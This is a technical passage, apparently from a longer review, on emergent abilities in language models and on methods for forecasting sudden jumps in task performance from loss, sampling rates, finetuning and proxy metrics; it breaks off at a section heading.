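A benchmark score is also an average over questions, so it can hide opposing trends among them. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks. They grouped the questions by difficulty and scored them with a continuous metric, a variant of the Brier score. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose, fell, then rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. These trends offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began its second rise.

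The table shows an invented four-option test, half of it easy and half hard. It uses accuracy to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 48% | 22% | 35% |
| 5 (largest) | 66% | 34% | 50% |

The second model does worse than chance on hard questions, which can happen if it has learned enough to pick a plausible wrong answer. From the last column alone, the first three models would seem to be guessing and to have learned nothing from one size to the next.

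Wu and Lo turned the finding into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. The forecaster sorts the questions into easy and hard groups and fits a curve to each, using only models below the point where the total begins to rise. The forecaster then extends both curves to larger models and combines them into a forecast for the whole task. The separate curves may show signs of the coming rise that the flat total does not. For example, the decline on easy questions may slow before it reverses. The invented table has too few model sizes to show this, and straight lines through the second and third models would predict 25% for the fourth.

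The method has a practical weakness, because Wu and Lo set the threshold by hand. A researcher can see where the rise begins from the results for all 56 models, but a developer who has trained only the smaller ones does not have that information.

Differences between seeds can also produce a U-shaped curve. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even as the successful runs kept improving. Developers can test for this by repeating the training with different seeds. The separate curves for easy and hard questions should look much the same each time if the two are cancelling out, as in Wu and Lo's account, but should change if the cause is luck.

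### What a leaderboard can reveal

A study of thousands of models found no jumps. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, object that most claims about emergence are based on between three and 30 models. They used results for 1,186 models, with 10 million to 180 billion parameters, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on the same tests. In 2025, Sun and Wang published a larger analysis that added 4,569 models on six harder tests.

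According to Berti and colleagues, none of the twelve benchmarks in the 2025 analysis showed a sharp transition. Scores changed continuously with model size, in U-shaped or wavy curves. Beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones, further gains became unpredictable, and scores declined on three of the harder tests. Sun and Wang call the pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

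Pooling results from different model families can hide a jump that occurs in every family. If ten families each jump from 20% to 80% on a test, but each at a different size between 1 and 10 billion parameters, each jump raises the average across families by only 6 points. A plot of that average against size would therefore show gradual improvement.

In the first leaderboard dataset, 63% of the models were fine-tuned and only 13.5% were listed as pretrained, so post-training affected most of the scores. The main measure of scale was parameter count, which doesn't reflect how much text a model was trained on. In Du and colleagues' experiments, 6-billion-parameter models trained on at most 500 billion tokens stayed near chance on MMLU, while one trained on 3 trillion tokens eventually rose above chance. Plotting scores against size would put all these models at the same position on the size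 axis and hide the bend that appears when scores are plotted against loss.

The statistical method also makes smooth results more likely. Sun and colleagues fitted flexible smooth curves, which tend to turn a step into a slope. They adjusted for architecture and type of training, but these adjustments raise or lower a whole family's curve and do not line up jumps that occur at different model sizes. The data also include few large models. Only 2%, about two dozen, had between 35 and 80 billion parameters.

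The leaderboard studies are better evidence against a universal size threshold than against jumps within one model family. If every model gained some ability at 10 billion parameters, the jump should appear across thousands of models, however they were trained. To find a jump within one family, researchers need many model sizes or training checkpoints from that family, and several runs with different random seeds at each size.

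### Sorting the jumps

Some jumps vanish under a continuous metric. GPT-3's arithmetic is the standard case, but Berti and colleagues dispute it. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more questions, they plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 1% to 10%. Berti and colleagues say that on longer answers the largest model still showed a tenfold gain over the smaller ones. A jump that vanishes under one continuous metric may still appear under another. The leap in identifying chemical elements disappeared when the BIG-bench team gave partial credit, but Berti and colleagues list it among the jumps that remained with partial credit.

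Other jumps remain when the metric is changed, including the bend on MMLU and C-Eval. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Whether models learned the biographies changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture, and the change appeared in validation loss, which is a continuous measure. In these cases, a better scoring rule will not give forecasters a smooth trend to extend. They have to know the threshold from earlier models, or find an earlier sign of the jump by examining groups of questions separately or looking inside the network.

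A third group of jumps depends on the random seed. In a single run they look the same as jumps that persist, and telling them apart requires repeated training. Du and colleagues' result probably does not belong in this group, since three models of different sizes began to score above chance at about the same loss, which would be unlikely if the jump depended on the seed. But three runs are few, and the 28 smaller models never reached the threshold. At the largest scales, training hundreds of copies of a model costs too much, so a developer with a single run may be unable to tell whether a new ability was certain to appear at that size or had a one in three chance.

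## How can an abrupt change hide inside a smooth loss curve?

A model can learn a skill suddenly without visibly changing its average loss if the skill matters for only a few tokens, or if the model learns many other skills at other times.

Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 4 nats to 1. The model's probability for the right token rises from 2% to 37% in those places. The average loss falls by only 3/100,000, or 0.00003 nats, for example from 2.00000 to 1.99997. In the invented scaling curve used earlier, ten times the compute lowered the loss from 2.50 to 2.29. Matching that drop would take 7,000 skills of this size.

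The change is easy to see in the loss on the tokens where the skill matters. A held-out set of 10 million tokens contains about 100 of these, and their average loss falls by 3 nats. Someone who doesn't know which tokens to check has only the overall average, which thousands of unrelated changes also affect.

### Adding up the steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve consists of such steps. They call the indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill "quanta" and make three assumptions. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first. And the frequencies at which quanta are useful follow a power law, so that the *k*-th most common one helps with this share of tokens:

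$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here *α* is a positive constant, and *ζ(α+1)* is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. The derivation also assumes that each token depends on a single quantum, with a loss of *b* before the model learns it and *a* afterwards. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

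The sum covers the quanta that the model still lacks, and replacing it with an integral gives the power law on the right. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, and loss falls as a power law in model size with exponent *α*. If every quantum requires the same number of examples, rarer quanta need proportionally more data, and loss falls as a power law in data with the smaller exponent *α*/(*α*+1). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quanta model to training that repeats a limited body of text. Repeating the text adds no new rare quanta, so model size and the amount of unique text together limit how many quanta a model can learn.

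The table shows the sum for *α* = 1, a value invented for easy arithmetic, and a loss that drops by 3 nats on each token the model learns to predict.

| Quanta learned | Avoidable loss left (nats) | Drop from the next quantum | Drop as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.015 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.00018 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0000018 | 0.1% |

After a model has learned *n* quanta, learning the next one removes about *α*/*n* of the avoidable loss. The early steps might be visible on a plot, but after a few hundred quanta they would be too small to see.

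In this model, a task score jumps if the task depends on one quantum, or on several close together in the sequence, and rises gradually if the relevant quanta are spread out. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. If a skill helps with one token in 100,000 and a language model needs 10,000 examples to learn it, the model should acquire it after about a billion tokens. But developers would need to identify the skill, count its uses and know how many examples it takes to learn.

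### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data built to fit its assumptions. The data contained 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask required a small network to compute whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask abruptly after a plateau, roughly in order of frequency, while the overall loss fell smoothly. This shows that discrete steps can add up to a power law, but it does not show that language has the same structure, because the experimenters built the data from separate subtasks.

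Even on this data, the theory overestimated how much longer rarer subtasks take to learn. It predicted that a subtask ten times rarer would take ten times as long, but the measured relation gives about 6.5 times. The loss therefore fell faster over training than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

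Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens of real text with the open Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several, so the assumption of one quantum per token is wrong for most tokens. The theory could still hold if those tokens each depend on several quanta, but learning could also be gradual. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their "riskiest assumption". They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance, like the differences between seeds in the small addition models.

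"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested the power law in frequencies by grouping 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, meaning the parameter changes that would improve the model's prediction of each token. If each group stands for a quantum, a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of −1.08, which follows from the measured loss exponent of 0.083. The measured slope was −1.24, which the paper considers compatible with the theory because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2. The test is lenient, since a slope of −1.24 implies a loss exponent of 0.24, nearly three times the measured value.

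Other theories also predict a smooth power law, so the power law alone is not evidence of hidden steps. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for dataset size from two properties of text: how quickly a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token, and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. Its predictions agreed well with the loss curves of transformers trained on TinyStories and WikiText.

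*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for steps. The team tracked the loss on individual tokens while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, fell within a fairly short period and levelled off again. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the midpoint of the fall the learning time. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and the learning times were close to a power-law distribution.

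They then tested whether these times alone could explain the overall curve. They replaced every token's own curve with one average shape, centred on that token's learning time, and added the copies together:

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

where *p(τ)* is the distribution of learning times and *g* is the average shape of a token's rate of improvement. The result closely matched the speed at which the real loss fell. The same method worked across 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 runs with models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters. Individual tokens also had similar learning times in three runs with different seeds, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the timing.

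This is good evidence that the loss curve averages over changes that happen at different times, but weaker evidence that skills are indivisible. An S-shaped curve fitted to a token's loss picks out the largest drop even if there were smaller ones, so the result is consistent with Michaud and colleagues' finding that most tokens improve at several scales. Wang and colleagues also calculated the learning times from saved checkpoints, after the drops had happened.

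However, learning times measured in one run were useful in further training. The team used a 290-million-parameter model to identify text with many tokens that models learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they gave this text more weight during those steps, validation loss fell 11% faster. Learning times can therefore help predict where the loss will fall next, at least with the same kind of model and data. The experiment did not relate learning times to any task score.

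### Changes that researchers have seen

A quantity that moves before the task score does could give warning of a hidden change. Researchers call such a quantity a progress measure and often compute it from the model's internals.

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that fetches information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Ottoline Brandt" once, the head helps the model complete the next "Ottoline" with "Brandt", even if the name never appeared in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes how these heads form within a short window of training.

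Repetition is so common in text that this change shows up in the overall loss as a small bump. The bump is the only point in training where the loss curve is not convex, meaning that the loss starts to fall faster when its descent would normally slow down. One-layer models don't have the bump. Olsson and colleagues say that a skill such as arithmetic emerging would be "microscopic" on the same curve.

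The bump appears while the heads are forming, so it gives no advance notice. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined the timing in small transformers that had to find the right label among examples in the prompt. At first the networks chose at random between the two labels shown. Then the loss suddenly dropped to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. The study's progress measure, induction strength, is a head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. Induction heads emerged as the loss dropped, so the measure identified the mechanism but did not predict the jump. The researchers also had to know what an induction head does to define this measure.

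Grammar learning in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, offers a better case for early warning. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen and colleagues found a brief period in which attention heads began to link grammatically related words. This internal change coincided with a steep drop in the loss and came before the model's grammatical abilities improved. To detect the change, the team had to decide in advance which grammatical relations to look for.

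In grokking, a network can make internal progress well before its test scores improve. A small network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, soon gets nearly every training example right but does no better than chance on new ones. After many more passes over the same examples, its test accuracy suddenly rises to nearly 100%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews research showing that the internal circuits for the correct method form gradually while test accuracy is still flat.

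*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, is the best-known account of this process. They worked out the algorithm a small network had learned for modular addition and used it to measure how far the algorithm had developed at earlier stages of training. Their work shows that a jump in test accuracy can have a gradual, measurable cause. But they could define the measures only because they had already studied a network that had the ability. A developer watching for an unknown ability would have no finished algorithm to work from.

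In their own experiment, Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds, and counted the real words in its output. Around epochs 230 to 250, the pattern of word use changed abruptly, although training and validation loss stayed smooth throughout training. At about the same time, the average length of correct words rose from 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

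Hong and Hong see this as a real reorganisation because several measures changed together. But all of these measures depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect, and a word counts as correct only if every character is right. Steady gains per character could produce a steep rise under such a rule, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed with GPT-3's arithmetic. The measures also describe the model's output rather than its internal workings, and they changed at the same time as the spelling ability. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for a hidden transition, and it gives no evidence that one can be predicted.

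### Searching without naming the skill

In all of these cases, researchers knew what they were looking for. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that searches for abrupt changes without starting from a list of skills. It splits the loss by individual example and by direction of movement in the model's parameter space.

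The second split is useful because learning one skill can mask learning another, even on a single token. Suppose training moves the parameters along two directions, A and B. In three successive periods, movement along A changes a token's loss by −0.1, −0.5 and 0, while movement along B changes it by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.4. The token's total loss falls by 0.4 each time, which hides the sharp drop along A in the second period.

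POLCA first chooses directions along which the loss surface curves most strongly. For an example *x* and a direction *b*, it estimates the change in loss between two checkpoints as

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the loss along *b*, and the second is the distance that the parameters *θ* moved along it. The method then groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that they rely on the same skill.

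The team tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. In 417 + 385, for example, the model must carry a 1 from the units to the tens. When the team grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected the position of the digit in the answer, and carries made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, carries made up 97% of the best group. About 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The 97% figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because POLCA groups the tokens separately for each direction and so has more chances to produce a nearly pure group.

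In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions the team kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The search did not require anyone to name these patterns, but people had to interpret the groups afterwards.

POLCA can't yet give warnings during training. It discards directions along which the average loss rose between the first and last checkpoints, so it needs the complete run. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test whether the hidden breakthroughs came before improvements in a task score. In the arithmetic experiment, they measured the model every 20 training steps, and they acknowledge that saving checkpoints this often and calculating the directions may require too many resources for larger models.

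### The order of skills in larger models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which skills appear in larger models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, they tested 91 simple tasks on checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks were elementary, such as translating a French word into English. Others combined several operations, such as translating the word and writing it in capitals. They recorded when each model's accuracy on a task first passed 80%.

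Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, even those trained on different data. Over 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The average fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. Combined tasks usually emerged no earlier than their components, but in 22 of 76 cases a combined task emerged before at least one of them.

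Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change during training without using scores from that task. They compared the model's internal activity on the combined task with its activity on other tasks, then estimated the accuracy curve from those of the most similar tasks. The average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points across models. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the prediction was almost perfect for translating from French to English in capitals but much weaker for the reverse direction.

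This method reconstructs a learning curve and would need changes before it could forecast one. Liu and colleagues measured internal activity only on prompts the model answered correctly, so the method cannot handle a task on which the model always fails. It also estimates a task's missing score at each stage of training from the other tasks' scores at that same stage. The researchers excluded tasks whose scores barely changed, most of which the models never learned.

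The stable order may be more useful in practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could check whether a new model is acquiring skills ahead of or behind schedule. If earlier models learned one task and then another soon after, a new model's success on the first would be a reason to expect the second. But such a schedule can't be used to predict when an ability that no model has yet shown will appear.

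## How are task jumps predicted from loss?

Forecasting a jump requires a measure that changes across small models while their task scores stay flat. Researchers have tried the loss on correct answers, the success rate over thousands of attempts, the score after finetuning, and the score when the model receives part of the solution. They fit a curve to each measure in small models and extend it to a larger one. The methods differ in how far ahead anyone has tested them and in whether they work when every available model still scores at chance.

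### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Two-step prediction first forecasts a large model's loss on the correct answers, then converts that loss into a predicted accuracy. This is close to the test Wei proposed in the dispute over metrics. Meta used the method in 2024 to forecast the accuracy of its Llama 3 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to eight multiple-choice tasks with less compute.

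They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models: four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text. The first step fits a curve to the loss on the correct answers, measured in bits per byte:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each task. The second step fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, from loss to accuracy:

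$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

Here *b* is roughly the guessing rate, and *a* is the height of the rise above it. *L<sub>0</sub>* is the loss at which half the rise is complete. *k* sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. The team fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *N* and *D* are in billions, *A* = 0.2, *B* = 2, *E* = 0.5, and both exponents are 0.5. A model with 16 billion parameters trained on 1,600 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.5, or 0.60. If *a* = 0.75, *b* = 0.25, *L<sub>0</sub>* = 0.7 and *k* = −10, its predicted accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or about 80%.

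| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 25 billion | 1.30 | 25% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.90 | 34% |
| 16 billion (forecast) | 1.6 trillion | 0.60 | 80% |

Here too, a small error in the loss produces a larger error in accuracy. If the loss were 0.65 instead of 0.60, the large model would score 72%.

Bhagia and colleagues tested their forecasts on two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets, and the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much as the largest ladder run. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on four tasks, including MMLU, and were off by about 4 points on average across all eight. The worst forecast was for ARC-Challenge, with a relative error of about 17%. Forecasts were less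 accurate for tasks on which the small models' loss and accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints, so a forecaster can tell beforehand which predictions are likely to be less reliable.

We can learn little about jumps from these results, because Bhagia and colleagues chose a question format that avoids them. In the usual format, the prompt lists all the options and the model names a letter. Models can do this only once they have several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues instead had the model assign a probability to each option separately, as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one as its answer. Small models already make measurable progress in that format. They largely left the usual format to future work because its scores were harder to extrapolate from the ladder.

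The first step works even before accuracy jumps. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the loss on correct answers remains informative on maths and programming tasks where small and medium models have close to zero accuracy. This loss followed a single curve when plotted against loss on general text, across several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text.

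The second step is difficult because it needs some models on the rising part of the sigmoid. Suppose every available model in the invented example had a loss between 1.1 and 1.3. The sigmoid above would fit their scores, but so would one with *L<sub>0</sub>* = 0.5 and *k* = −6.7. Over that range, the two curves differ by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the noise in most tests. But at a loss of 0.60, the first gives 80% and the second 50%.

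### Sampling until something works

A model that almost always fails may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and that rate can be extrapolated. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which measures such rates directly. For each question, the tester draws answers from the model until *r* of them are correct, with *r* usually 1 or 2, and records the number of attempts *K*. The estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. The tester stops after about 100,000 attempts, which limits the resolution in practice.

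To extrapolate the rate, Hu and colleagues turn the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain jumps into a forecast:

$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

*P* is the success rate, and *α* and *c* are constants, with *c* reflecting the length of the answer. The formula implies that the logarithm of −ln *P* falls linearly with the logarithm of model size.

In a hypothetical example, a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one with 400 million succeeds once in 435. The values of −ln *P* are 9.2 and 6.1, so a fourfold increase in size multiplies −ln *P* by 0.66. If that ratio holds, two more fourfold increases bring −ln *P* to 4.0 and then 2.6, which correspond to success rates of 1.8% and 7%. On a 100-question test with one attempt per question, both original models would probably score zero.

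The team trained two series of models on different mixtures of data and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They made one forecast from the average over each test and another by fitting a curve to each question, since easy and hard questions improve at different rates. For hard questions with too few successes to fit a curve, they forecast the loss on the reference answer and converted it to a success rate using the relation found on easier questions.

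| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from separate questions | Forecast from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval), first series | 5.99% | 5.99% | 6.55% |
| Programming (HumanEval), second series | 4.28% | 4.40% | 5.19% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

The first forecast in the table is off by 0.05% of the true value, a figure the paper's abstract highlights. The forecast for Emoji Movie, a task where the model names a film from a row of emojis, is off by 19%, and fitting each question separately made the forecast worse.

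PassUntil detects progress before a jump in task performance better than ordinary testing does, but Hu and colleagues tested it over only a small increase in compute. With training data proportional to model size, the 2.4-billion-parameter model needed about 2.6 times as much compute as the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model still failed more than 90% of the time on every task, so the experiment did not test whether the same curve holds through a steep rise to high scores.

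On five of eight tasks in which models had to follow unusual patterns from examples, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". On the other three tasks, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even after 100,000 attempts. The team proved that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole chain. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, with a faster-improving one becoming dominant as the model grows. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but they acknowledge that their test of this idea was superficial. If they are right, a forecaster who sees only the slower mechanism will expect the ability to appear later than it does.

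PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. And it needs more answers per question as the success rate falls. At one success in 100,000, a single question takes about 100,000 answers on average.

### Moving the jump with finetuning

Finetuning can raise task scores in models that would otherwise score at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that finetuning on more task examples made scores start rising in weaker models. They extrapolated from this trend to estimate how capable a model must be before its score starts to rise with only a few examples in its prompt.

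The forecaster takes checkpoints from one pretraining run, finetunes each on different amounts of task data, and plots the scores against pretraining loss. For each amount of data, the plot is flat down to some loss and then rises:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B$$

*L* is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, *B* is the flat score and *A* is the slope of the rise. *E(D)* is the loss at which the rise begins after finetuning on *D* examples. An "emergence law" describes how that point moves:

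$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The forecaster fits all the constants together, then sets *D* to the number of examples in the prompt.

Suppose the rise begins at a loss of 2.15 after finetuning on 6,400 examples, 2.10 after 1,600 and 2.05 after 400. Each fourfold cut in data lowers the starting loss by 0.05, which corresponds to *α* = 1. Three more cuts leave about six examples, a typical number for a prompt, and give a predicted starting loss of 1.90. This prediction can be made before any model reaches that loss.

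Snell and colleagues tested this with open models called OpenLLaMA. They fitted the law to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and used checkpoints with 7 and 13 billion to find the loss at which the rise began. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of that loss. They then removed the later 3-billion checkpoints to see how early a prediction could succeed. On MMLU, the first model to rise above chance had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model required for a successful forecast. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for commonsense questions.

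A tolerance of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for Meta's Llama 2, Snell and colleagues estimated that scores on APPS, a hard programming test, would begin to rise at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, with an uncertainty range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because no such model existed.

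Unlike the sigmoid, this method can use models whose ordinary scores are all at chance. It also doesn't depend on a smoother metric. Snell and colleagues found, as Du and colleagues had, that even the probability of the right answer on MMLU stayed flat before it rose. But the forecaster needs task data for finetuning, and the most useful runs often used a few hundred examples. The law also predicts only where the rise begins, not how high scores will go.

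This method predicts less far ahead than forecasts for tasks that models can already do. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's programming performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those models already solved some of the problems. The method's lead of two to four times the compute may cover less than one generation of models.

### Leaving out the loss

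A forecaster may not need loss at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that two-step prediction adds the errors of one fit to those of another. The team, at Apple, predicts accuracy *Q* directly from training compute *C*:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the forecaster first rescales *Q* so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The curve has the same form as PassUntil's, with compute in place of model size. If one model solves 10% of a set of problems and another with ten times the compute solves 20%, −ln *Q* falls from 2.30 to 1.61, a factor of 0.70. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers it by the same factor to 1.12, which corresponds to a score of about 32%.

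The team fitted the curve for each of twelve benchmarks to models trained with up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs and forecast models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points and was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. Krajewski and colleagues also report that direct prediction extrapolated better than two-step prediction on their own models.

Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, the average error exceeded 30 points. Differences in the amount of training text per parameter may partly explain this. Krajewski and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for their main forecasts, while the OLMo 2 models had seen about 380 to 580, well beyond the ladder's maximum of 200. But Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version with separate terms for model size and data. Its average error was 1.8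 points on a test set that included runs with 160 tokens per parameter, more than any run used in the fit, so the choice of curve probably matters too.

Direct prediction from compute can forecast how far a rise in task performance will continue, but only after the rise has begun. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curve only to models that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Compute is also a poor guide when developers change their methods. If a new training recipe produces a better model for the same compute, the old curve will underestimate that model's performance, but measuring its loss might reveal the improvement.

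### Replacing the average loss

Several papers from 2026 still predict accuracy from an intermediate measurement, but replace the average loss with a more informative one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses solutions written by experts or strong models. The forecaster feeds these solutions through the model being studied and records figures at each token, such as how highly the model ranked the token that came next. The forecaster then averages each figure across tokens, in some cases giving extra weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. Combining ten measurements with eight weightings gives 80 possible proxies. The forecaster picks the one that extrapolates best within the early part of training, then fits a curve from that proxy to accuracy.

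The test followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, from 80,000 training steps to 1.4 million, about 18 times as many. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the proxy's typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the proxy was the most accurate on only five of the ten, and on a set of easy science questions it was off by 4.9 points while the forecast from loss was off by 0.1.

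A model that can't solve a problem may still follow the expert's solution, so the proxy can improve before accuracy jumps. On six harder reasoning tests, the chosen proxies fit smooth curves over a fourfold increase in training, with an average error of 3% of their range. However, the paper did not use those pretraining curves to forecast accuracy on the harder tests, which is necessary for predicting a jump.

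A model's internal activity may also predict task performance better than loss does. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to estimate from this activity whether the model would solve a given problem. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.79 at separating successes from failures, while a fit from training loss scored 0.58. The probes estimate what a checkpoint can do now, which takes less compute than testing it, so this result does not show that they can forecast a later model's performance.

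In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast task scores instead of using a fixed formula. NeuNeu receives a model's task scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It outputs a range of likely scores for a later point in training. The team trained it on 144 public pretraining runs, each tested on 66 tasks.

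NeuNeu was given the first 20% of each new training run and forecast the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted to average loss, even though the sigmoid had the advantage of being given the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on model families absent from its training data, including one with a different architecture, where the sigmoid's error was about four times as large as on familiar models.

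The test contained few dramatic rises, at least on MMLU, where always guessing the average score from the training runs would have given an error of 3.9 points. NeuNeu reduced this to 2.0, but a version given only past scores, without token probabilities, had an error of 2.1. The probabilities helped more on HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible ending to a passage, cutting the error from 0.9 to 0.5 points. These results are good evidence that average loss discards useful information, but weak evidence that a trained forecaster can predict a jump from a flat start.

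### Giving hints

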